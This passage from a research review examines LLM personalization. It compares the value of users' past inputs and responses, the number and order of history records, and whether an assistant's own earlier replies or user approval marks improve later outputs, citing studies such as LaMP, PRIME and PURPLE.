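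Style is probably not the only thing that matters, though. If it were, any of the user's texts would work about equally well, whatever their subject. Patel and colleagues compared the user's four most relevant texts with four random ones by the same user, over three models, three tasks and three metrics. The relevant texts scored higher in all 27 comparisons. The metrics reward shared wording, so they may exaggerate the value of a shared topic, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. Writing from the style description without the sample texts also scored worse in all 27 comparisons, so the samples must have contained something that the description left out.

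### Three routes from user to text

*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between style and content more formally, using a causal graph in which a user's text has three sources. The context can shape the text directly, as when everyone who reviews a film mentions the lead actor. The user can also shape it directly, for instance by using the same catchphrase about everything. Finally, the two can interact, as when a user picks out particular aspects of a particular film.

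These correspond closely to the constructed cases. The columnist's habit of phrasing headlines as questions comes directly from the user, so responses alone reveal it. The reviewer's love of horror is an interaction between user and context, so it shows up only when each response is paired with its input. Text that comes from the context alone carries no information about the user, and a past input is largely context unless the user chose or wrote it.

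To find out which words in a text reflect the user, Zhao and colleagues compare the probability of each token with and without the history h:

effect on token y_t = p(y_t | x, h, y_<t) − p(y_t | x, ∅, y_<t)

Here t is the token's position. Tokens with an effect above 0.05 count as driven by the user's preferences, and the training procedure gives them seven to nine times as much weight as other tokens. With Qwen2.5-3B, this procedure raised ROUGE-1 on book reviews to 0.232, from 0.166 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of history. The gain was much smaller with the 7-billion-parameter version, from 0.388 to 0.412.

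The method works as a training technique, but it gives only limited support to the claim about responses. The history h includes both past inputs and past responses, so the subtraction can't separate their effects. Because the comparison is with an empty history, a token can also count as preference-driven even if any book reviewer's history would have made it more likely. Subtracting the probability under a matched stranger's history would better isolate the user-specific effect.

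### When the user wrote the input and somebody else the response

So far, "response" has meant something the user wrote or chose. Past responses may be more useful only for that reason, in which case past inputs would be just as useful if the user had written them. LaMP offers some evidence against this, since inputs alone did worse even on the tasks where the user had written them. A better test would use records in which the user wrote the input and someone else wrote the response.

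*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) uses data of this kind from Change My View, a Reddit forum where a user posts an opinion, other people try to change it, and the user gives a mark called a delta to any reply that succeeds. The past input is the user's own post, and the past response is a stranger's reply that earned a delta. The model must predict which of ten replies to a new post earned the delta. The test covers 133 posts by 41 users, and the score averages four measures of how highly the model ranked the right reply.

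PRIME's main comparison concerns training, not prompting. For each user, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights on that user's history, in several different ways:

| Training on the user's history | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Reproduce the user's posts | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| Write the user's posts from their titles | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Write the approved replies, given the posts | 25.5 | 28.0 |
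| Pick the approved reply from a list | 31.2 | 30.2 |

Training Llama on the user's own posts helped, while training it to write the approved replies made it slightly worse than no personalisation. This suggests that the response is not always the useful half of a record. It also fits the view that authorship matters, because the user wrote only the inputs in this dataset.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Qwen shows almost no difference between the two kinds of training. With 133 test posts, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is as large as the gap for Llama. Averaging over ten runs doesn't help, because all ten use the same posts. Training on replies also differs from using a response-only prompt, since the model still received the user's post and had to generate the reply from it. Finally, learning to write persuasive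 replies may be poor practice for choosing between them.

The last row of the table suggests a refinement of the authorship account. Training the model to pick the approved reply from a list gave the best score for both models. The user chose that reply but didn't write it, so its wording depends mostly on the stranger who wrote it, and only the choice depends on the user's type t. The informative part of a record may therefore be whatever the user did, whether that was writing a post or awarding a delta. However, two other training methods scored only 26.3 and 24.5 with Llama, which doesn't fit this explanation, because they showed the model approved and rejected replies side by side and should have made the user's choices clear.

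These results don't show what would happen if the history were put in the prompt. When Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang put three past discussions there, Llama scored 26.9 with the most recent ones and 25.7 with the most relevant, compared with 26.6 with none. They did not separate posts from replies in that test.

They also tested the finished system by replacing a user's trained weights and profile summary with another user's. Both models did best with the user's own weights and summary. Oddly, they did worst with those of the most similar user and recovered somewhat as the replacement became less similar. In contrast, in the news-sorting test by Romanova and colleagues, a similar user's history was a much better substitute than a random one.

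PRIME's similarity measure may explain this pattern, because it compared users' posts, which are the past inputs. Two people can post about the same subjects but be persuaded by different arguments, so a model given the wrong person's data would make confident mistakes on subjects the data cover. On subjects the data don't cover, they would have less influence and the model would rely on its general knowledge. If this is right, similar inputs don't reliably predict similar responses on this forum, whereas for news categories the subject nearly determines the answer. But adding the replies that users had approved to the similarity measure didn't change the pattern much, and with only 41 users, the "most similar" one may not be very similar.

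### Which results fit which account

| Account | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the user | Responses are enough for habits that ignore the input, and other habits need pairs | Pairing mattered for ratings but hardly for headlines, titles and tags | Strangers' compressed histories did as well on film tags |
| Format | Anyone's responses help equally, and responses without inputs fail | Random labels cost little in 2022 | Response-only prompts worked, and a user's own random record beat a stranger's on film tags |
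| Style | The user's own responses help even when they are off topic | StyleVector's gains without any retrieved records | Relevant texts beat random ones by the same user, and a random paper of the author's own lowered title scores |
| Authorship | Inputs help as much as responses if the user wrote them | Llama's scores in PRIME | Inputs alone did worse on LaMP even when the user had written them |

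The inference account fits best, but partly because almost any regularity can count as a "type", including a favourite subject or a style. It therefore covers much of what the other accounts explain, and it is hard to prove wrong unless someone specifies in advance which habits depend on the input. For ratings, one could sort reviewers by how much their scores vary with the kind of product. If the account is right, mismatching products and scores should reduce the usefulness of a history most for reviewers whose scores vary most, and hardly at all for those who give nearly everything the same score.

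A different experiment, using the Change My View data, could test the authorship account. A frozen model would receive only the user's past posts in one prompt and only the approved replies in another. If the posts helped more, the advantage of responses on LaMP would seem to arise because the user's most revealing action in those tasks happens to be recorded as the response.

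## How do the number and order of past records change the output?

Past responses alone are much shorter than full records, so more of a user's history fits into the prompt. Wu and colleagues saw this as a practical benefit of their finding about responses. Their fine-tuned Flan-T5 accepted only 512 tokens and did better with many responses than with full records cut to fit. Current models accept far longer prompts, but more history doesn't always help them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, quality peaked at five records and was lower at ten.

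### More responses in 512 tokens

Wu and colleagues gave the model between 10% and 50% of each user's records, starting with the most relevant. For an average user, that means 16 to 80 film records or 29 to 144 headline records. A film description averages about 92 words, so even 16 full film records would take up roughly 1,900 tokens, nearly four times the limit. They report that shortening such prompts to fit caused substantial losses.

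With responses alone, the F1 score for film tags rose from 0.571 to 0.626, and ROUGE-1 for headlines rose from 0.182 to 0.188. On ratings and paper titles, full records did very badly when there were too many of them, and response-only lists did better.

The gain was probably larger for film tags because leaving out the inputs saves much more space for them than for headlines. If the request takes half of the 512 tokens, the other half holds about two full film records or 80 tags, compared with about five full headline records or 20 headlines. Eighty tags also give a much better estimate of a user's habits than two. If someone tags 30% of films as comedies, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 32 percentage points from two films and 5 points from 80.

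Part of this advantage therefore comes from the length limit, so it doesn't show that inputs are useless. Salemi and colleagues had already tested a way around the limit called fusion-in-decoder, in which the model encodes each record separately and combines them only when it writes the answer. With 16 full records, this method reached an F1 of 0.607 on the film-tag test set, against 0.519 for the best version with all the records in one prompt. Full film records, too, helped more when there was room for them. But the method did slightly worse than a single prompt on headlines (0.180 against 0.186) and titles (0.431 against 0.450), so extra room doesn't always help.

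In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ten full records took up 1,755 tokens, which is over three times Flan-T5's limit but a small part of what many current models accept. Response-only lists would still use fewer tokens with these models, but their advantage in quality may shrink or disappear. To test this, researchers would need to give a model the same records in both formats, with enough room for all of them.

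### From one record to ten

Wu and colleagues found that Flan-T5 benefited more from a user's own records as their number rose from one to four, but records beyond that tended to add noise. Salemi and colleagues found that more records helped on most tasks but lowered scores on some. Both studies had the 512-token limit, so the declines could be due to text being cut off.

Liu and colleagues removed that explanation by never cutting a record. They gave the frozen Qwen3.5-9B a fixed number of records chosen by Contriever and averaged the results over the six public LaMP tasks and three runs:

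| Records | Quality index | Tokens added | Outputs worse than with no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

The first five records raised the score by 2.56 points, with 1.41 of those coming from the first record. The fourth and fifth together added only 0.26, and adding five more records lowered the score by 0.78.

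Ten records made nearly a third of the outputs worse than using none, but the average score still rose because the gains on other requests outweighed the losses. Some of the losses may be trivial. Almost any change to a prompt can alter the wording of a headline, and ROUGE may fall because the headline has lost one word it shares with the reference.

Length alone may not explain the drop at ten records. The retriever supplies its best matches first, so the sixth to tenth records are less relevant than the first five. They also come later in the prompt, between the best records and the request. Liu and colleagues caution against treating five as the best number in general, and an average over six tasks can hide differences in the best number for each task.

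They also searched for the smallest sufficient history on 300 requests. For each request, they took six candidate records and tried every ordered selection of up to four, which makes 517 possible histories including the empty one. They scored each history on how much its records helped and how specific they were to the user. Always using four records came close to the best achievable result on 64.1% of requests, and used 248 more tokens on average than the best history.

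### Deciding when to stop

Because the useful number varies from request to request, the controller that Liu and colleagues trained can stop after any record, or before the first. It predicts three things for every option: how much more probable the user's real response will become, how user-specific that benefit will be, and how many tokens it will cost. After putting them on comparable scales, it combines them as

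net value = gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.10 × cost

The controller stops selecting records when no remaining record has a higher predicted net value than stopping. It learned to predict these values from training requests for which the researchers knew the real response and had tried many possible continuations. For a new request, it uses only the request and the candidate records.

The resulting histories made 15.0% of outputs worse than they were with no history. Three records from Contriever took up slightly more space and made 18.6% of outputs worse. Users with long histories got more text than users with short ones (727 tokens, compared with 302), and their outputs were more often worse than with no history (18.0%, compared with 13.7%).

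To check whether the controller stopped at the right point, Liu and colleagues made it continue and add its next one, two or three choices:

| Records added after the stop | Higher net value | Better output, but no higher net value | No better or worse | Worse output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 35.9% |

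Adding three records did harm far more often than it raised the net value. When the retriever, rather than the controller, chose the three records, adding them made 43.9% of outputs worse.

The case for stopping is weaker when only one record is added. Leaving aside the 18.0% of requests where the net value rose, the output improved in 28.9% of cases and got worse in 16.9%. Someone who cared about quality and could use more tokens might want one more record than the controller chose. Removing the token penalty from the formula also lengthened histories, from 512 to 741 tokens, and raised the quality index slightly, from 99.9 to 100.2.

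### Most relevant first, last or in the middle

Wu and colleagues tested order with full records from the most relevant 10% of each user's history, as ranked by BM25. They put the most relevant record first, last or in the middle. When it was in the middle, relevance fell towards both ends, so five records numbered from most to least relevant would appear in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, 5.

| Task and metric | Most relevant last | Most relevant in the middle | Most relevant first |
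|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.707 | **0.714** | 0.711 |
| Film tags (F1) | 0.568 | **0.584** | 0.576 |
| Ratings (MAE, lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.298 | **0.291** |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.152 | 0.154 | **0.161** |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.428 | 0.430 | **0.435** |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.520 | **0.524** |

Putting the most relevant record first worked best on four of the six tasks, and putting it in the middle worked best on the other two, all by small margins. In film tagging, the middle position had an accuracy of 0.611 against 0.606, a difference of three or four of the 692 films in the validation set.

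Wu and colleagues concluded that records near the start of the prompt have a larger effect, but the limit on prompt length could have produced the same pattern. They don't specify how they shortened prompts that were too long. If they cut the end of the list, the order determined which records the model received.

Suppose the columnist's 29 most relevant records are numbered from most to least relevant, and the prompt has room for only the first five it is given. With the most relevant first, the model receives records 1 to 5. With the most relevant last, it receives records 29 to 25. With the most relevant in the middle, it receives 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20, which are hardly more relevant. The middle and last arrangements should then score about the same, and the first should do clearly better, as happened with headlines and titles.

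Another sign of trouble is that one record seems to have worked better than 29. In the runs by Salemi and colleagues, the same model scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.167 on the test set with one headline record chosen by BM25. In those by Wu and colleagues, it scored only 0.161 on the validation set with the top 10% of records in the best order they tried. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different users.

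Tweets are short enough to avoid the problem. An average user has about 18, so the top 10% is only about two. With two records, the middle arrangement is the same as putting the most relevant last, which would explain why both scored 0.520. The 0.004 advantage from putting the most relevant first could be a real effect of position, but it is small enough to be chance.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with response-only lists on four tasks. Putting the most relevant responses first worked best for ratings, headlines and titles, and its advantage grew as the lists got longer. For headlines and titles, truncation could again be the cause, since 144 headlines don't fit into 512 tokens either. Truncation is less likely to explain the ratings result, because half of an average reviewer's history is only 94 single-digit scores. The ratings result is therefore better evidence that early positions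 matter, at least for this model.

A more direct test would move one useful record through every position while keeping the others in the same order, in a prompt with room for all of them. Otherwise, the order of the other records changes along with the position of the best one.

### PURPLE: learning what to include and where

Newer work has tried to learn a good order from the model's own results. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents PURPLE, a system that picks five of 20 candidate records for a frozen model. A small neural network scores each record between 0 and 1, taking into account the request and the other candidates. In training, the system samples many ordered selections. When a selection makes the user's real response more probable, the system raises the scores of the records in it.

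The sampling uses a Plackett–Luce model, which fills the positions one at a time. The chance that a record takes the next position is its score divided by the total score of the records still available. Suppose three records, A, B and C, have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there is room for two. The probability of choosing A and then B is

(0.6 / 1.0) × (0.3 / 0.4) = 0.45

and the probability of choosing B and then A is

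(0.3 / 1.0) × (0.6 / 0.7) ≈ 0.26

PURPLE treats the same two records in a different order as a different history. After training, it stops sampling and puts the five highest-scoring records in the prompt, highest first. A record's score therefore determines both whether it is included and how early it appears, so PURPLE can't learn that a very useful record works best at the end, next to the request.

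Yuan and colleagues tested the order separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each request, they kept the five records PURPLE chose and compared its order with five random orders out of the 120 possible. They did the same for three other ranking methods, including Contriever. PURPLE's order was the best of the six more often than the other methods' orders were.

This suggests that order still affects a newer frozen model, and that putting the records with the highest learned scores first works better than a random order. Five records also made for a much shorter prompt than the long lists Wu and colleagues used. But the test measured only how often an order won, not by how much. The model also picked its words partly at random, so two runs with the same order could have produced different headlines and scores. Since the comparison was with random orders, it doesn't show whether the first position,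 the last or some combination made the difference.

PURPLE's gains over Contriever are modest, and better order probably accounts for only part of them, because PURPLE also improves the selection of records. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised film-tag accuracy from 47.2% to 49.6% and ROUGE-1 for headlines from 0.172 to 0.176. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 0.4 points for film tags and 0.002 for headlines.

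Which records are best to include seems to depend a good deal on how they work together. When Yuan and colleagues scored each record separately, citation accuracy on a smaller model, Phi-4-Mini, fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. Two records that are useful alone may repeat or contradict each other.

Results on tweets were slightly worse when PURPLE used ten or 15 records instead of five. Liu and colleagues also found a decline at ten. However, 15 tweets is nearly the whole history of an average user in that task, so PURPLE has little to choose from at that number.

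Liu and colleagues later compared their controller with PURPLE, which always used five records. The controller scored higher on all six tasks with 44% fewer history tokens. Annotators who compared headlines and tweets from the two systems preferred the controller's 58.7% of the time, and roughly half of the remaining comparisons were ties. The two systems also choose records differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from varying the number of records.

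### Order in time

A history can also be arranged by date, which could help if a user's habits have changed. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) converts past records into a learned numerical prefix and gives recent ones more weight. The system tagged 75.1% of films correctly, and 71.4% when it ignored both the dates and the order of the records. The effect was smaller for paper titles. These results concern the value of knowing which records are recent. They don't show whether a record's position in a written list matters, because the records don't enter the prompt as text.

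Models that read a user's history as text don't reliably benefit from date order. Islam and Faruk's *Prompt-Based LLMs for Position Bias-Aware Reranking in Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found that shuffling a user's film history improved a model's recommendations, while instructions meant to reduce its bias towards certain positions had no useful effect. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled histories of video-game purchases and found almost the same average quality as with the original order. However, the language model's results varied much more between orders than those of two conventional recommenders, and chronological order wasn't consistently the best.

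## Do an assistant's own past replies help, and does the user's approval matter?

People produced every past response in LaMP, whereas most past responses in a chat are the assistant's replies. Unless the history shows that the user approved of these replies, they are evidence of the model's habits more than the user's.

LaMP and experiments on chats also measure success differently. LaMP compares the output with what the user really wrote, so a model does well by matching the user's habits. Experiments on chats usually test whether the new answer is correct or useful, regardless of who asked. They also stay within one conversation, where a message such as "make the second one shorter" makes no sense without the reply before it, even though that reply may reveal nothing about the user. These experiments can therefore show whether keeping old replies makes answers better, but not whether it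 makes them more personal.

### Real chats with the replies taken out

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Each had five to ten rounds and covered subjects such as coding, maths, business and creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters answered the user's messages from the second round onwards, first with the full conversation in the prompt and then with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each answer based on a reduced version with the one based on the full conversation, and picked a winner or declared a tie separately for quality and for staying on topic.

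| What the model received besides the new message | Models that held up on quality | Models that held up on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and its reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, and a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The test was lenient: a reduced version counted as holding up if its confidence interval overlapped with that of the full history or came within 10 percentage points of it. Even so, the summaries often beat the full replies, with roughly an eighth of the text. With full replies in the prompt, the models tended to repeat what was already in the conversation. Summaries made the typical answer about 25% shorter.

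Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly. The average loss was probably small because 36.4% of the messages were self-contained requests that needed no history. On other messages the loss could be severe. For example, one user asked for citations and then wrote that the second one didn't work. Without the earlier reply, a model can't identify that citation.

Despite the paper's title, the replies in the main experiment came from the original chats, not from the models being tested. Those in WildChat were written by GPT-4 models. Such replies may help a model with 4 billion parameters because they are better than it could write, and may hurt GPT-5.2 because they are worse than its own. In a follow-up experiment, Huang and colleagues used each model's own earlier replies, and removing them often made no clear difference. This may be because a model gains little from rereading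 its own work, or because the judge can't detect small differences.

One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's quality verdicts and agreed with 74. The people who had written the messages never rated the new answers, so "quality" here means a third party's judgment.

Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide, for each message, whether GPT-5.2 should receive the earlier replies. It preserved over 99% of the performance of always including them, but still used 87% of the tokens. Many of the replies turned out to be unnecessary, but predicting which ones was evidently harder than finding this out afterwards.

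### Errors that carry over

Old replies can also make new ones worse. In one of the real conversations, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and three messages later asked for t-SNE, another such method. The model wrote correct code when the earlier code was left out of the prompt, but when it was included, the model copied a setting that suited UMAP and introduced a bug.

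To see how common this is, Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for errors of this kind in GPT-5.2's answers to 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 answers (14.3%), across 59 conversations, and the researchers reviewed some of these by hand. The largest group was 39 answers in which GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had just asked for something else. Another 30 answers reused faulty or irrelevant code, and 27 repeated a false statement.

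Long prompts can make models less accurate regardless of content, so the researchers tested whether length was the cause. For the 96 cases in these three groups, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or Python snippets, and regenerated the answer. Claude Haiku flagged none of the new answers. In one, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it had apparently processed the filler as its own writing.

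This rules out length as a sufficient cause, but the result was close to guaranteed, because a model is very unlikely to repeat a false statement from a reply that is no longer in the prompt. A new answer without the carried-over error was not necessarily better overall, since the filler also replaced anything useful in the old replies. Some of the 96 errors might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original replies in place.

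Maths problems are a more direct test because their answers are right or wrong. Huang and colleagues used 103 school-level word problems whose details the user reveals one message at a time. Models do worse on these than when they get the whole problem at once, and removing their earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. In some cases, a model had invented a missing detail early on and still relied on it in the final answer.

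### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with 627 tasks in six families that included maths, code and database queries. A simulated user revealed each task's requirements over several messages, and the model replied to each message. All five models scored lower this way than when they received the whole task in one message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop averaged 0.186 and ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

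The researchers then replayed the finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. That gain is about a seventh of what the models had lost by getting the task in pieces, so the earlier replies explain only a modest part of the loss.

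The average also conceals effects in opposite directions:

| Conversations | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Tasks that call software functions | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Coding tasks | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| All tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 only | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The loss on coding may occur because an early reply contains a draft program that the model can extend as new requirements arrive. In a function call, by contrast, a value that the model guessed too early may persist after the user has supplied the right one. Neither explains why DeepSeek did worse on average without its replies while the other four models did better.

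Cutting the replies to one word also shortened the prompt, so Li and colleagues tested another version that repeated "Acknowledged" until it took up as much space as the original reply. On 264 conversations spread across the models and tasks, the short version raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched version by 0.068. (Both figures exceed 0.027 because this sample had a different make-up.) Removing the original content therefore helped about as much when the prompt kept its original length, though the interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have a small effect. This test is better evidence than the filler test on flagged errors because it measured whether the final answers were right, and the researchers chose the conversations before they knew the results.

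### Editing one reply at a time

Changing all the replies at once can't show which of them mattered. Li and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that they call Turn Surgery:

1. Choose a conversation in which the model did clearly worse than it had with the whole task in one message.
2. Change one of its earlier replies to "Acknowledged" and leave everything before that point alone.
3. Replay the user's later messages, and let the model write new replies to them.
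4. Score the final answer, then restore the original conversation and repeat the procedure with the next reply.

They applied it to 237 conversations, with about six edits in each. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final answer. On average, though, editing improved the result at only 31.5% of the positions in a conversation, left it unchanged at 57.6% and made it worse at 10.8%. How close the reply was to the end of the conversation made almost no difference, so keeping only the latest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

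The figure of 63.7% probably overstates how often a single bad reply caused the failure. The procedure starts with conversations that went badly, and some of those would have gone better on a rerun without any edit. Testing six edits also means six reruns. If each had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the edit, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%. Li and colleagues found some such variation even with the models' random word choice turned off. They ran 60 of the most consequential edits three times each, and 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time.

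Another limitation is that the user's messages are replayed unchanged. A real user who got "Acknowledged" instead of a draft would have written something different next. The results show how a conversation depends on the assistant's replies when the user's messages are fixed, and they may not hold for a live conversation.

### Changing the output without improving it

These experiments make it necessary to separate two questions about a past reply r in a history H. One is whether r influences the output at all, meaning that the probabilities of possible answers change if r is missing. The other is whether it improves the output:

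benefit of r = E[score | H] − E[score | H without r]

where E is the average over the answers the model might give. A reply can have a large influence and a benefit near zero, if it helps about as often as it harms.

The Acknowledged experiment comes close to this. In the 1,924 conversations whose final answer was either right or wrong, removing the replies changed the result in 498, or 26%. Of those, 303 went from wrong to right and 195 from right to wrong, so the share of right answers rose by only 5.6 percentage points. Some answers would have changed on any second run, so the true influence of removing the replies is smaller than 26%, but it is still likely to be well above 5.6%.

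Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, measured influence more directly. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt programming problems, then put ten earlier attempts at the same problem in the prompt and counted how often the model produced one of them again. The share of its programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3% without the attempts in the prompt to 34.3% with them. The worst attempt's share of outputs rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, a larger increase than the best attempt's, which went from 1.1% to 1.8%.

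In LaMP, the right answer is whatever the user wrote, so a model that imitates the user's past responses will usually score better. When Wu and colleagues found that past responses mattered more than past inputs, they were therefore measuring influence on the output and improvement in it together. In a chat history, the past responses are the assistant's own, and the same tendency to imitate leads the model to repeat its earlier output, good or bad. Their strong effect on the output is not a reason to keep them.

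### What a "like" could tell the model

A mark of approval could make those replies more useful, because it would show which ones are worth imitating and what this user likes. For the second purpose, the inference formula used earlier for past responses needs a small change. Let r_i be the assistant's reply to the request x_i, and let a_i be the user's reaction, such as a like or a dislike. A reader who wants to know the user's type t then computes

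p(t | P) ∝ p(t) ∏ p(a_i | x_i, r_i, t)

Here the assistant's reply is part of the record's input, and the user's reaction takes the place of the past response because it is the user's own act. If the user never reacted to a reply, that record has no a_i and adds nothing to the product, though the request may still be informative. A reaction without its reply also adds little, since a list of likes shows only that the user tends to like replies. Reactions should therefore behave like LaMP's product ratings, the one task where Wu and colleagues found that pairing inputs with responses mattered.

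How much a like reveals depends on how freely the user gives them. Suppose an assistant offers the columnist three headlines phrased as questions and she likes all three. Half of all columnists prefer questions and like 90% of such headlines. The other half have no such preference but are easily satisfied, and like 70%. The probability that she prefers questions is now

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.7³) = 0.729 / 1.072 ≈ 68%

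In the earlier example, three question headlines that she had written herself brought a similar probability up to 98.5%, because few columnists of the other type would have written them. Here, a dislike is more informative than a like. If she rejects a single question headline, the probability falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

### The experiment that would isolate approval

It isn't enough to compare a history of liked replies with a history of disliked ones. Liked replies tend to be better written and more accurate, so a model could benefit from them without using the marks at all. The reply has to stay the same while the mark changes. Let s(r, a) be the user's rating of a new answer when the history contains reply r with mark a, and let s(∅) be the rating when the reply is missing. Then

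effect of the reply = s(r, unmarked) − s(∅)

effect of approval = s(r, liked) − s(r, unmarked)

and a third version, s(r, disliked), shows whether the model can use a rejection. The experiment should include replies that the user really liked and replies that the user really disliked. A true mark should then raise the rating and a false one should lower it. If all three versions score the same, only the presence of the reply matters.

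Adding a condition with replies that this user liked and another user disliked would show whether the benefit is personal. Most people like a clear and correct reply, so even a stranger's like is evidence of quality. Matched substitution was necessary with whole records for the same reason.

Histories suitable for this comparison exist. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses records containing a request, the reply the user preferred and a reply the user liked less. None of the studies below runs the full comparison with real users, but several cover parts of it.

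### Marked replies in the prompt

The closest match is an experiment in *PersonalLLM* (2024), with simulated users. Each "user" was a different weighted mixture of ten reward models. For 1,000 such users, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to five earlier requests similar to the new one, together with replies by other models, in one of four forms:

- the reply the user scored highest
- the reply the user scored lowest, marked as a losing reply
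- that same lowest-scoring reply, falsely marked as a winning one
- the highest and lowest replies together, each correctly marked

The user's reward mixture then scored the new answer. Winning replies alone worked best. With the losing replies, correct marks led to better answers than false marks, although the text of the replies was identical, so the model made some use of the marks. All four forms, even the falsely marked one, beat an empty history, most likely because the example replies came from models stronger than Llama-3-8B. No version had unmarked replies, so the experiment can't show whether a correct mark is better than none.

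The tendency to imitate would explain why adding the losing replies made things worse, since the model may copy any reply in the prompt, even a rejected one. Rejections do seem useful when the task doesn't involve writing a reply. In a second experiment in *PersonalLLM*, the task was to find other users with similar tastes, and the best method used the difference between winning and losing replies. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting a model's style to its users, likewise found that a classifier needed both preferred and rejected replies to identify what a user wanted.

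Kwon and colleagues found almost no effect from showing a model how its past attempts had scored on automatic tests. They kept the attempts fixed and gave the model true, inverted or random scores. Six models worked on 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, for 360 combinations of model and problem. Past attempts with true scores improved the result in 147 of these, but true scores beat both inverted and random ones in only 14. The scores did push the model in the right direction, but a score's effect on the probability of repeating an attempt was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt.

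Another of their findings limits what this implies for approval. Shuffled and corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones, so the model was apparently not using the attempts' content, and a score would not help it choose which content to reuse. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the models had to learn from their own past guesses which label belonged to which kind of text. Removing or inverting the marks on those guesses eliminated nearly all of the gain over a prompt with no examples. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), whose tasks included creative writing, also reported worse results without scores. Liking a reply is closer to these two cases if the model has to work out what the user liked about it. But a test score measures correctness, which is the same for everybody, and none of the three studies involved a user's taste.

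### Judgments from real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used real people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies to test how well language models predict which of two new replies the same person would prefer. When Llama-3.3-70B received examples of the person's earlier choices, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on the Chatbot Arena dataset and from 54.4% to 57.8% on the PRISM dataset. The Chatbot Arena gain is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, but the PRISM gain is well outside its margin of about 1.2 points. A model with 3 billion parameters did not improve on either dataset.

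So a record of what someone chose can help a large model predict what they will choose next. The examples also included the model's own reasoning about each choice, and the researchers kept the sets of examples that worked best on a few held-out choices. Part of the gain may come from these steps. Testing the same pairs with the choices hidden or reversed would show how much of the gain depended on the person's choices. Predicting a preference is also easier than writing something that satisfies it.

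*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) covers both prediction and generation, but for proposals rather than finished replies. Nineteen computer scientists used a research assistant that writes reports from scientific papers. Before each report, the assistant proposed up to eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones they wanted. This produced 8,103 user decisions to approve or pass over model-written proposals, a kind of past response that LaMP lacks.

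GPT-5 then had to predict the users' later decisions from earlier ones:

| What GPT-5 received | F1, averaged over ticked and unticked actions |
|---|---|
| This user's past decisions | 0.683 |
| Equally many decisions, drawn from all users | 0.600 |
| Only how often this user ticked actions | 0.592 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 0.497 |

The user's own decisions helped clearly more than a mixture of everyone's. The gap of 0.083 is nearly three times its standard error, if one treats the two scores as independent. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with random strangers in LaMP, because other users' decisions also concerned other research topics. The third row fits the point about pairing, since a user's approval rate without the actions they approved helped far less than the full record. There is no row that keeps the actions and removes the ticks, which would measure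 the effect of approval.

In a follow-up, 18 of the researchers wrote ten new requests each. GPT-4.1 proposed actions on the basis of four kinds of information, and the users ticked what they wanted without any quota:

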